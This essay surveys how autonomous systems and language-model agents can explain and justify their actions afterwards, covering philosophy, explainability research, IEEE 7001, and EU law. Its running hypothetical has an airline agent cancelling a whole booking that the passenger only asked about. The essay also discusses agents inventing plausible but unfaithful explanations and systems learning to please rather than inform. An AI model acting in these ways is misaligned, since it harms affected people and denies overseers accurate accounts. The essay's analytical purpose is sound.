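# Explaining and justifying the actions of highly autonomous systems after the fact

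## What it means to explain or justify an action after the fact

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, exploration robots, and agents, which are programs, now common in business, that let a language model work through a task using software tools. When such a system does something harmful or merely odd, people want to know what happened and why, and often whether it should have happened. A retrospective explanation is an account, given after an action, of what happened and what caused it. A justification is an account of why the action was right or permissible. It names the norms (laws, policies, instructions, social rules) that the action served and those that it broke.

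In a hypothetical case, an airline runs an agent that handles customers' messages overnight, unsupervised. One evening a passenger with a booking for two writes that the other traveller has fallen ill and asks about the options. During the night the agent cancels the whole booking, refunds $340 and emails the passenger to confirm. The passenger, who still meant to fly, complains the next day.

Anyone who answers that complaint faces four questions. The first is what the agent did. It read a message, looked up a booking, called a cancellation tool and a payment tool, and sent an email. The second is what caused it to do that. The wording of the message presumably played a part, and perhaps so did the way the cancellation tool works, the airline's instructions, or something in the language model's training. The third is what reasons the agent had, meaning the considerations it was acting on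 when it cancelled. The fourth is whether cancelling was right.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the others unanswered. Even a perfect log of the night does not identify the cause. If the cause turns out to be a tool that can only cancel whole bookings, the airline still doesn't know whether the agent should have used that tool. The confirmation email may well contain a sensible reason that had no part in the decision.

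### Explanation, justification and excuse

People can defend their conduct in two main ways, which Austin (1961) distinguished in *A Plea for Excuses*. A justification denies that the act was wrong, while an excuse denies that the person was responsible for it. In Austin's example, someone who dropped a tea-tray could justify it by saying "an emotional storm was about to break out" or excuse it by saying "there was a wasp."

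To justify the cancellation, the airline might argue that its fare rules void both tickets when one traveller withdraws, and that by acting that night the agent saved the passenger a refund that would have lapsed by morning. To excuse it, the airline might concede that the cancellation was a mistake but point out that the booking system had presented the two tickets as a single item. If the justification holds, the agent should do the same thing next time, but if only the excuse holds, the airline should prevent it from happening again.

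Austin allowed for someone else to plead on the accused's behalf, and for an agent that will usually be the airline's staff. But an excuse that clears the agent tends to shift the blame to whoever built the booking tool, wrote the instructions, or decided that nobody needed to watch at night. Austin also thought that few excuses clear anyone completely. Excuses and justifications are sometimes hard to tell apart. Somebody who pleads provocation may mean "I wasn't really myself" or "I was entitled to hit back", and Baron notes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers and lawyers have struggled to agree on exactly how the two defences differ.

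Both of these depend on an explanation, which is distinct from either. Each defence in the tea-tray example describes what else was happening at the time. The airline cannot tell which defence it has unless it knows whether the booking system showed one item or two.

### The reasons that moved the agent and the reasons for the act

The word "reason" has several senses, and mixing them up causes much confusion about machine explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an act. A motivating reason is a consideration someone acted on. An explanatory reason is whatever explains the act, whether or not it favoured the act or anyone considered it. For example, a finance minister might have a normative reason to tax sugary drinks, because the tax will reduce child obesity, but have a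 different motivating reason, which is that it will help a spouse's low-sugar drinks company.

In Othello's case, all three differ. He kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. That is his motivating reason, but it is false, so there is no normative reason of that kind. His belief that she was unfaithful explains the killing. The booking case may have the same structure. If the agent took the message to mean that neither traveller would fly, its motivating reason was that both had dropped out, which was untrue. The fact that it read the message that way explains its action.

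The encyclopedia entry is about people, and most of the accounts it covers require that someone who acts for a reason at least believe it. Whether a language model believes anything is disputed, but the airline only needs to ask which consideration in the agent's inputs or working text actually led to the choice.

It can be hard to establish which reason an agent acted on, even when every candidate reason is true. The entry gives the example of a person who sees two reasons to vacuum early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but acts on only one of them. Now suppose the agent had both the passenger's message and an instruction to close open requests by morning. The email cites the message, which is real and relevant, but the agent might still have cancelled because of the instruction.

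Hindsight adds a further complication, which the entry illustrates with a case from Judith Thomson. Somebody comes home and flips a light switch, and by an unforeseeable coincidence this burns the neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to have flipped the switch, but they did nothing wrong given what they knew. Some philosophers hold that only facts a person could have known affect what they ought to do, while others keep both verdicts for different uses. Keeping both seems better in the airline's case. What the airline owes the passenger depends on all the facts, including a phone call that never reached the agent, but whether the agent was at fault depends only on what it did with the information it had.

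### Why the questions come afterwards

When a person approves each step, much of the questioning happens before the action. A clerk who has to confirm the cancellation of a booking can ask the reason for it, and refuse. Without the clerk, people ask the same questions later, after the refund has gone out and perhaps after somebody else has bought the seats. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, list the usual reasons for operating without a human: the place is remote or dangerous, events are too fast or complex for a human, or the system is cheaper to run. They expect such systems to be subject to reporting requirements after an accident or a near miss, and want the report to state what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve.

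Explaining what an agent did is different from explaining a single prediction, which is what much of the research on explainable AI has dealt with. When a bank's model refuses a loan, there is one application, one output and one fixed model, and an analyst can resubmit the application with a higher income to see whether the answer changes. An analyst can't simply rerun what the agent did that night, because what it looked up first determined what it saw next, and the cancellation changed the booking system itself. The mistake that mattered may lie several steps before the step that did the harm. The agent also had options that a loan model lacks, such as writing back to ask which of the two seats the passenger wanted to give up, and a decent explanation has to cover why it didn't.

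### The task as Langley and colleagues set it

*Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes a system that has a complex set of objectives, needs extended activity to reach them, and has background knowledge about its domain. Such a system must produce records of the decisions it made while planning, acting and monitoring, a summary report in terms people can follow, and understandable answers to questions about particular choices. In the paper's example, a robot plans and carries out a military mission, then summarises it and answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. Langley and colleagues expected this to be far harder than explaining choices one by one as they arise, as a recommender system does.

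They held that the task calls for four abilities:

1. The system can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
2. It can report which actions it carried out, in more or less detail as needed, and relate them to its inferences, goals and plans.
3. It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it can also propose what would have been better in hindsight, and describe what it would have done had things gone otherwise.
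4. It can put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar.

Whether the conduct also met the norms that applied is a separate matter, one that Langley later took up under the name "justified agency".

The airline's agent could probably manage the second ability from its trace, the recorded sequence of its observations, its actions and the responses it received. The first is more doubtful. Langley and colleagues assumed a planner that searches through explicit alternatives, so the system can store a list of the options it rejected. A language model may not have made such a list at the time. If someone asks it the next morning what else it considered, it may produce one only then. In 2017 the same researchers already thought that the shift to statistical learning had made explanation harder, and they knew of no system that had all four abilities.

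They did name two forerunners, both military. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that explains the decisions of a simulated fighter pilot. After a mission, the user picks a line from the pilot's summary, such as "I started using my weapons", and asks for the reason. Debrief recalls the situation, disconnects the pilot program from the flight simulator, and reruns the decision. It first changes nothing, to check that the pilot would still fire. Then it removes features of the situation one by one, and if the pilot acts differently without a feature, that feature counts as a reason. Explaining the decision to use weapons took seven altered reruns, two to establish that the enemy aircraft mattered and five to find which facts about it did.

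Debrief is attractive because its answers rest on an experiment and do not depend on what the pilot program reports about itself. Such tests can still miss causes. If the passenger's message and the instruction to close requests were each enough to cause the cancellation, removing either one alone would change nothing, so neither would appear to be a cause.

Ten years later, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described a similar feature in Full Spectrum Command, a US Army training game in which the player commands an infantry company of about 120 simulated soldiers. After a mission, the player can replay the fight, click on any soldier and choose questions from a menu. A set of rules also picks key events from the mission log and marks them on a timeline. The feature was partly meant to help players assign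 blame correctly. Several layers of program lay between an order and a soldier's movement, and players who couldn't see the connection might blame the software for failures caused by their own orders. Langley and colleagues saw it as a limitation that both programs explained systems that reacted using stored knowledge, not systems that made their own plans.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

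An explanation given in a debriefing can satisfy everyone present and still be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the now usual distinction between plausible explanations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its result. An explanation of an action is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the action. They worried about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome.

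An explanation can be useful without reflecting how the model decided, as a deliberately absurd hypothetical system shows. The system highlights the words in a text that supposedly drove a model's answer, but it actually picks random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers.

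Langley and colleagues wanted human judgement to be central to evaluation, with people rating how clear and suitable the answers are and how much trust the system inspires. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right, such ratings measure only plausibility, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Langley and colleagues also suggested testing whether people who have questioned the system can predict what it will do in new situations. This test is less open to the objection, because an invented reason should lead to poor predictions.

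Agents built on language models produce fluent prose easily, so the gap between a convincing explanation and an accurate one is wide. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, warns that a coherent and persuasive explanation can miss what influenced the output, as experiments on models' stated reasons have found, and it treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem. An explanation can also contain the right information but be unreadable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component puts a model's internal states into words and another recovers the states from those words. The components could develop a private code that preserves the information perfectly but that no human can read.

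An explanation probably can't be perfectly faithful to the process it describes, because any explanation simplifies. Jacovi and Goldberg called the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given kind of case. An explanation must still meet a minimum condition. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* calls this condition independence, meaning that the explanation has to be checked in a way that it could fail. "The agent misread the message" meets the condition because it implies that a clearer message would have led to a different result, which can be tested. "The agent was trying to help" doesn't meet it, since it fits whatever the agent did.

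### What an account can point to

Even a faithful account must attribute the action to some cause. This may be an algorithm or component, such as a cancellation tool that only handles whole bookings. It may be a pattern of behaviour, such as the agent's tendency to complete some action when it could ask about an unclear request. Or it may be data, which includes both the information the agent had that night and the data used to train its language model.

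Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, complained that most work on explanation stopped at the inputs to the current decision and left out how the model came to be the way it is. Their example is a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Knowing which parts of the image the system relied on helps somewhat, but the people in charge will also want to know what in its training led it to rely on them, since that may suggest where else it will make the same error.

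They also maintain that only one explanation truly matches a system's decision process. This seems too strong unless one adds, as they do elsewhere, that it holds at a given level of abstraction. The tool, the habit and the training examples behind the habit could all have contributed to the same cancellation, and an account of any one of them could be correct but incomplete. Each account needs different evidence. A single trace may be enough to show the tool's role. The airline would have to look at many other nights to show a habit, and it would need access to trace that habit to training data, which a company renting its language model from someone else is unlikely to have.

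## Who asks for an explanation and what each needs to know

Several people may ask why the agent cancelled the booking, and no single answer will suit them all. The engineer who maintains the agent would find it very useful to know that the cancellation tool only accepts whole bookings. That answer would be of little use to the passenger, who wants a seat on a flight.

### Six audiences and their questions

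People who use or run a system mostly want to predict what it will do. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper about a draft standard, suggests that typical questions for a care robot are "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if I fell down?" The answer should come within seconds, while the person is still deciding whether to step in.

An explanation also has to contain the right information. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked people to rate six kinds of explanation for odd behaviour by a kitchen robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Explanations that named the circumstances behind the action averaged 4.4, while those that only restated the action averaged 1.5 and those that only gave the overall goal averaged 1.6. If someone asks a robot to put cups in the dishwasher and it goes there empty-handed, it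 helps to hear that the robot can't open the door while holding cups, but not that it is tidying the kitchen.

An operator who wasn't watching, such as the airline's shift manager who arrives to find a night's work already done, needs to know which parts of the work were unusual and which can still be undone. *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* (Stange and Kopp, 2023) describes a social robot that at first could explain only what it was doing at that moment. After a user study showed that people also needed to ask about earlier behaviour, the researchers gave the robot a searchable memory of its past actions.

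What people want to know also depends on whether something went wrong. According to *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), people who saw a robot do something unexpected but harmless wanted to understand how it makes decisions, but after a failure they wanted to know how to fix it.

The person affected may never have chosen to deal with the system at all. The passenger's question will probably be contrastive: why did you cancel my seat when I had only asked about the options? People tend to ask in this form even when they leave the second half unsaid, as Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) note in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. A good answer therefore has to deal with the option that the agent passed over. The passenger may also want to know what wording would have led to a different result, and above all whether the airline can restore the seat. That last part is urgent, because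 the airline may sell the seat within hours. (In some places the passenger also has a legal right to certain information.)

The right way to give an explanation also depends on the person receiving it. In *Explainable Robotics in Human-Robot Interactions*, Setchi, Dehkordi and Khan (2020) imagine a robot helping a person with dementia who is mumbling before a family visit. The robot notices dentures on the table and infers that the person is mumbling because they aren't wearing them. It tells the person, "You need your dentures to talk with your family." It can give the caregiver the full chain of observations and inferences. Both explanations rest on the same reasoning, but only the caregiver is in a position to check it.

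Developers have the most technical questions. They need to know which component produced the action, under what conditions it would do so again, and what change would prevent it. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York lists four purposes for explanations in safety assurance: to justify a decision, to correct errors, to improve performance, and to discover what most influences the learning process. The last three mainly concern developers. A developer can wait days for a full diagnosis, but someone has to decide whether the agent should run again before its next scheduled run.

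A safety certifier does their main work before the system goes into service. Winfield and colleagues divide it into verification ("is this system right?") and validation ("is this the right system?"). The evidence includes a technical specification and test results, and for more demanding assessments the source code and the origin of the training data. An incident matters to a certifier mainly as a check on that evidence. If the tests never included a message about one of two travellers, the approval had less evidence behind it than it seemed to. Booking agents rarely have an outside certifier, so an internal auditor would probably do this job.

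Accident investigators need to keep asking questions after other people would be satisfied. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator questioning a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian. Asked why it didn't stop, the car answers that another car was close behind and that it had no alternative manoeuvre. This is true but incomplete, and an investigator who stopped there might blame the traffic. By asking why there was no alternative, the investigator eventually finds that the car prioritised avoiding other vehicles because its image-processing module hadn't classified the pedestrian as human. The pedestrian was carrying packages that hid their shape.

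Investigators can take weeks to reach a finding, but they need records kept from the start. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* criticizes driverless cars for carrying only simple event recorders, whose data showed what had gone wrong but not why. Lawyers and expert witnesses later use the investigators' findings.

The public wants to know whether this could happen to them, who is responsible and whether anyone has fixed it. According to the IEEE's transparency standard, as quoted by GlobalSpec (2021), knowing that the problems "have been found and addressed" reassures society after high-profile accidents. A public account can wait until the facts are settled. It must also leave out some details that belong in the investigator's file, such as the companion's illness mentioned in the passenger's message.

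The table applies this to the booking case. The timings are rough judgements for an incident of this size.

| Who asks | Typical question | What answers it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (the airline's shift manager) | What did it do overnight, and does anything need undoing? | The night's actions, with unusual ones marked, and which are still reversible | Start of the shift |
| Person affected (the passenger) | Why cancel my seat when I only asked about the options? | How the agent read the message, why it didn't ask first, whether the seat can be restored and by whom | At once, before the seat is resold |
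| Developer | Which part caused this, and will it happen tonight? | The trace, the tool's behaviour, and the conditions that reproduce the cancellation | A stop-or-run decision the same day, and a diagnosis within days |
| Safety certifier (here an internal auditor) | Did our tests cover requests like this one? | Test evidence, limits on the agent's powers, and changes since approval | The next review, or before a suspended agent restarts |
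| Accident investigator | What sequence of events led here, and what would have prevented it? | Time-stamped records from the agent, the booking system and the staff who set them up | Records secured at once, findings in weeks |
| Public | Could this happen to me, and has the airline fixed it? | How often it has happened, who is responsible and what has changed, without personal details | Once the facts are established |

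People move between roles. Winikoff and colleagues report an interview study in which people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles that weren't theirs. At a small airline, one manager might be the operator, the investigator and the spokesperson on the same day. It is therefore safer to fit an explanation to the question someone has asked than to their job title.

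### The graded levels of IEEE 7001

The technical standard IEEE 7001-2021 is meant to turn these different needs into requirements that an assessor can check. IEEE, the engineering association, approved it in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. Winfield and colleagues, writing about the draft, believed it was the first attempt at a standard on transparency. According to IEEE's description, the standard covers software as well as robots, and economic and reputational harm as well as physical injury, so the booking agent would fall within it.

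The standard lists five groups who benefit from transparency: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses. It leaves out developers because they are expected to apply the standard. It also has no separate group for people affected by a decision. The passenger wrote to the agent and so probably counts as a user. The ill companion lost a seat without contacting the agent and seems to be a bystander. For bystanders, the draft's early requirements are that a system identify itself as a machine and warn them about the data it collects, which wouldn't help much with a lost seat.

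Each group has a transparency scale from 0 (none) to 5. In the draft's simplified wording for robots, level 1 for accident investigators is a device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions to the log and requires an established format. Level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. For users, level 1 is a manual and level 2 is an interactive manual. Level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if …?" The draft left level 5 for users undefined, but Winikoff and colleagues summarise it as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation.

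For the booking agent, level 2 for investigators would be roughly a time-stamped trace. An investigator could use it to establish that the agent cancelled both seats at, say, 2.14 a.m. At level 4, the trace would also have to include the agent's reason for cancelling.

Winfield and colleagues apply the scales to a fictional company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 rather than level 4 for investigators because the machine has few behaviours and doesn't learn. By the same reasoning, an agent built on a language model should reach level 4, since nobody can list in advance all the ways it might respond to a message.

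A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with an adequate manual might qualify. Winfield and colleagues say that a claim of compliance alone would be misleading, and they want the level stated for each group.

Each test checks only whether a feature is present, a weakness that has grown since 2021. At that time, a "why did you just do that?" function was beyond the state of the art in robotics, so having one at all was an achievement. A language model will now answer that question about anything it has done, but it may invent the answer. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information that is honest and relevant to the causes of an action, but an assessor who only checks for a "why" function would not learn whether its answers are honest. The drafters saw part of the problem and discussed whether a system's own interpretation of events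 might introduce errors that a plain log would not.

### From the single decision to the expectations of others

The IEEE scales grade how much a system provides. Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues (2021), in *Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations*, instead sort explanations by what they refer to. They borrow the idea from the study of animal behaviour, where a monkey's alarm call might be an automatic reaction to a snake or might reflect something the monkey wants or believes. Their running example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian who is pushing a bicycle. The levels, with an answer the car might give at each, are:

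- **Reactive:** how the system responded to its immediate inputs. The car did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle.
- **Disposition:** the goals, beliefs or memories behind the response. The car wanted to stay in the right lane because its exit was coming up.
- **Social:** what the system took others to be thinking or intending. The car believed that the pedestrian was giving way.
- **Cultural:** what the system took others to expect of it. The car had right of way and believed that the pedestrian would expect it to continue.
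- **Meta:** how the system arrived at the explanation itself, for instance how it concluded that the pedestrian was giving way and why it offered that as the reason.

A reactive explanation is enough for an image classifier, which has no goals worth asking about, but a car in traffic and the booking agent both act partly on guesses about other people. A reactive explanation of the agent's action might be that the message contained the word "ill". A social explanation would be that the agent thought the passenger no longer wanted to take the trip, which is much closer to what the passenger is complaining about.

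Dazeley and colleagues recommend that a system give its explanation one level at a time, after checking the question for false assumptions. "Why didn't the car give way to the pedestrian?" assumes that the car detected one, and if it didn't, the system should say so first. Otherwise, the system starts at the highest level involved in the decision and works down as the person asks more. This seems sensible for a passenger but suits investigators less well, because a plausible explanation may end the questions without being faithful. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that a system rewarded for satisfying people could learn to give pleasing explanations instead of true ones. They propose the meta level as a safeguard, as long as it comes directly from the system's workings and the system isn't rewarded for how much people like it.

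The accident that inspired the example shows another limit. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle, and Dazeley and colleagues stress that their sample answers are not a theory of why it happened. According to preliminary findings they cite, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that emergency braking was needed, but automatic emergency braking was disabled to avoid erratic driving. A conversation about the car's goals and its beliefs about the pedestrian could easily miss that the braking was disabled. Dazeley and colleagues do allow for ordinary causes outside their levels, such as a fault or a wrong setting, and an investigator would want to check those early.

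### How the explanation changes as autonomy rises

The purpose of an explanation changes with the system's degree of autonomy. Setchi and colleagues illustrate this with Thomas Sheridan's ten-point scale of autonomy, which runs from level 1, where the computer gives no help, to level 10, where it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 2 the computer offers a set of alternatives, so the explanation has to help a person compare them. At level 5 it acts only if a person approves, so it has to explain a tentative decision. At level 8 it acts first and informs the human only if asked, so any explanation is retrospective.

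The booking agent could work at any of these levels. At level 2 it would show a clerk choices such as a refund for one traveller, a refund for both or a change of date, with the cost of each. At level 5 it would propose cancelling both seats, and the clerk would need to see that the passenger hadn't asked for that. That night it worked at about level 8. Once it had acted, a comparison of the alternatives could no longer help anyone choose, but it was still evidence of whether the agent had considered them.

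The audience also depends on the level. At levels 2 and 5, the explanation goes to a clerk who knows the fare rules and has the booking on screen. At level 8, the first person to ask may be the passenger, who knows neither the rules nor what the booking record shows. One agent can also work at different levels for different actions. An airline could let it look up bookings freely but require approval for cancellations. The airline would then need a good explanation before each cancellation, but only a good record of each lookup.

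One drawback of giving explanations only on request is that people may not ask. In an interaction study by Stange and Kopp, participants hesitated to ask a robot for explanations even though the researchers had told them to.

### When a system should explain without being asked

Surprise is the trigger with the clearest evidence. In the kitchen study, Wang and colleagues gave 33 students and academics written scenarios in which the robot did something they probably wouldn't expect. Participants rated their surprise at each scenario from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation, giving 120 responses in total. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3 (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). If the ratings went into the model as 1 to 5, its fitted values imply that about 42% of people who weren't surprised at all would want an explanation, compared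 with about 89% of those in the middle of the scale. The sample was small and academic, and each person gave several responses, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests.

Wang and colleagues turned this into a rule that a robot can follow. For every action, the robot stores the set of actions that a particular user would expect next. If its next action isn't in the set, the robot explains the action and then adds it. This avoids repeated explanations, but it also treats any familiar action as acceptable. If the booking agent wrongly cancelled whole bookings every night, the shift manager would get an explanation for the first one and none after that. The passenger would still get one, because the agent would keep a separate set for them.

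People seem to want an explanation when an autonomous system fails, almost regardless of the details. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people recruited online watched a robot fail to hand over a cup that was, unknown to them, slightly out of its reach. The researchers made six versions by varying how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, and some versions gave more clues to the cause than others. Participants wanted an explanation in all six, but what they wanted explained varied. If the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they asked why it had disobeyed, and if it did nothing, they asked about its earlier behaviour. Since the robot failed in every version, the study doesn't show whether people also want explanations when all goes well.

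*When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) did include successes. In this pre-registered study, 186 participants watched 16 videos covering seven types of situation, from smooth interactions to errors and tasks the robot could not do. They said whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. This design is better suited to deciding when a robot should communicate, because it can separate situations that call for an explanation from those that don't.

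A departure from the plan deserves an explanation even if the new plan is a good one, because people may still be relying on the old one. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in Human Robot Interaction*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi asked 85 people to judge scenarios in which a robot folded and moved clothes, sometimes with errors or unexpected behaviour. Short explanations in real time scored highest for transparency, and detailed explanations given when the robot changed its plan came second. The agent's task that evening was to answer a question about options. When it moved on to cancelling, which the passenger hadn't asked for, it should have said so.

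Explaining an action is harder when it broke a norm. Stange and Kopp showed 97 people six videos of surprising robot behaviour, each with a spoken explanation by the robot. The explanations made every behaviour easier to understand except the one that was already clearest. They also made three of the four undesirable behaviours seem more desirable, but had no significant effect on how people judged the desirable ones. Stange and Kopp suggest that explanations are most useful for behaviour that people dislike. Such explanations need care, because one that makes an unwelcome act look better could do the same for a wrong one. If the airline had told the agent to get confirmation before any cancellation, the agent should state in its notice that it broke that instruction, and send the notice to the airline as well as the passenger.

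An agent should explain an action that may become irreversible without being asked, whatever people say they prefer, because the explanation has to arrive while the action can still be reversed. Someone can correct a wrong note on a booking a week later, but can recover a cancelled seat only until somebody else buys it. The agent emailed the passenger that night, but only to confirm what it had done. If the email had said that the agent took the message to mean neither traveller would fly, and explained how to reverse the cancellation, the passenger might have caught the mistake before morning.

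## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

No general law obliges anyone to explain what an autonomous system did. The existing duties are mostly European, and they depend on what the system was used for and what kind of harm it did. For example, a passenger who loses a seat can demand quite different information from a cyclist whose leg is broken by a delivery robot.

### Automated decisions about a person

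The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can insist that a human review the decision, and can contest the outcome. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

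Lawyers argued for years over whether that phrase amounts to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found CK's credit insufficient. The company later told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also supplied a score showing very good credit standing, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal, so the explanation was short and clear but apparently didn't describe what had happened.

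An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company should hand over much more, including the personal data used, the mathematical formula, and the value CK had received for each factor. The expert thought it should also provide other scores from the six months before and after, so that CK could check the answer.

The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Merely sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court reasoned that the right exists to help people understand the reasons for a decision so that they can contest it, and few could do so from a formula. A system's complexity does not excuse its operator from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how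 far different personal data would have changed the result.

For agents, the Court's holding on steps matters more than its holding on formulas. A trace is a detailed description of all the steps, so an airline that answers a complaint by sending the whole trace has not given the explanation it owes. The word "actually" comes close to making faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible account of a procedure that the system didn't follow fails the test. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain how it had reached the real result, and could not rely on the result it had sent to CK.

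The Court's suggested method suits agents less well. A credit company can recalculate a result with one detail changed, but an agent's operator would have to run the agent again, perhaps many times, since it may not behave the same way twice. The judgment gives no guidance on how much rerunning an operator must do.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell CK more because its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally allowed such refusals. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not permit this general rule, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to that authority or court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data.

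This also partly solves the problem of checking, because an authority that sees the protected material can test the company's explanation even if CK never can. But the process is slow. More than five years after an Austrian court found against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019, the parties were still arguing about what the company had to disclose.

With agents, the secret may also belong to someone else. The organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data has the duty to explain, and in the booking case that is the airline. If the airline rents its language model, the details of the model's training are the developer's secret, and the airline can't give them to a court because it has never had them. It would be wise for the rental contract to state what the developer must supply after a complaint.

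### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. One group of these systems is defined by the uses listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists, for example, systems used in workplaces, schools, policing, immigration and the courts, and systems that help decide who gets essential services. The other group is made up of products regulated under the laws in Annex I and the safety components of those products.

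These duties were due to start in August 2026, but shortly before then *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed many of them, mainly because the technical standards were late. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Article | What it requires for high-risk systems | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 12, record-keeping | The system can log events automatically throughout its lifetime | Postponed to 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
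| 14, human oversight | People can monitor the system, override it and stop it | Postponed to the same dates |
| 73, serious incidents | The provider reports the incident to the authorities and investigates it | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |
| 86, right to explanation | The deployer explains a decision to the person it affects | Applicable since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect yet |

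People probably can't rely on Article 73 or Article 86 before December 2027, even though both are in a chapter that kept its original date and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of incident reporting. Both articles cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. A job applicant rejected by an employer's software today could argue that Annex III already names recruitment. But the employer could answer that the list has no force until Article 6 applies, especially since Article 6 also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, and this is probably the better argument.

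The logging duty is fairly loose. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially, and must support monitoring by the provider (the company that supplies the system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it). The article specifies entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't require any system to record its reasons. Other articles, also postponed, require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

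Article 14 requires that the people supervising a running system be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and interrupt it. This also affects later explanations, because an investigator will want to know whether the person on duty could have stopped the system.

*Article 73*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The general limit is 15 days, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, but it has to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, an engineer who rewrites an agent's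 instructions to see whether the fault disappears could destroy evidence. The European Commission, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), asked for comments on how these rules should work in practice, but the Future of Privacy Forum found that the final guidance was still missing in summer 2026.

The AI Act's right to an explanation (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*) covers decisions that a person took on the basis of a system's output, whereas the GDPR's right is aimed at decisions with no real human involvement. The AI Act's right is narrower in other respects, because it applies only to Annex III uses, excluding critical infrastructure, and only where no other EU law already provides the same right. The deployer must explain the role the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation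 under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumers' organisation, insists that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86's wording doesn't guarantee that. An employer might claim to have complied by telling an applicant that its software ranked candidates and that it interviewed the top ten, without revealing why the applicant came fortieth.

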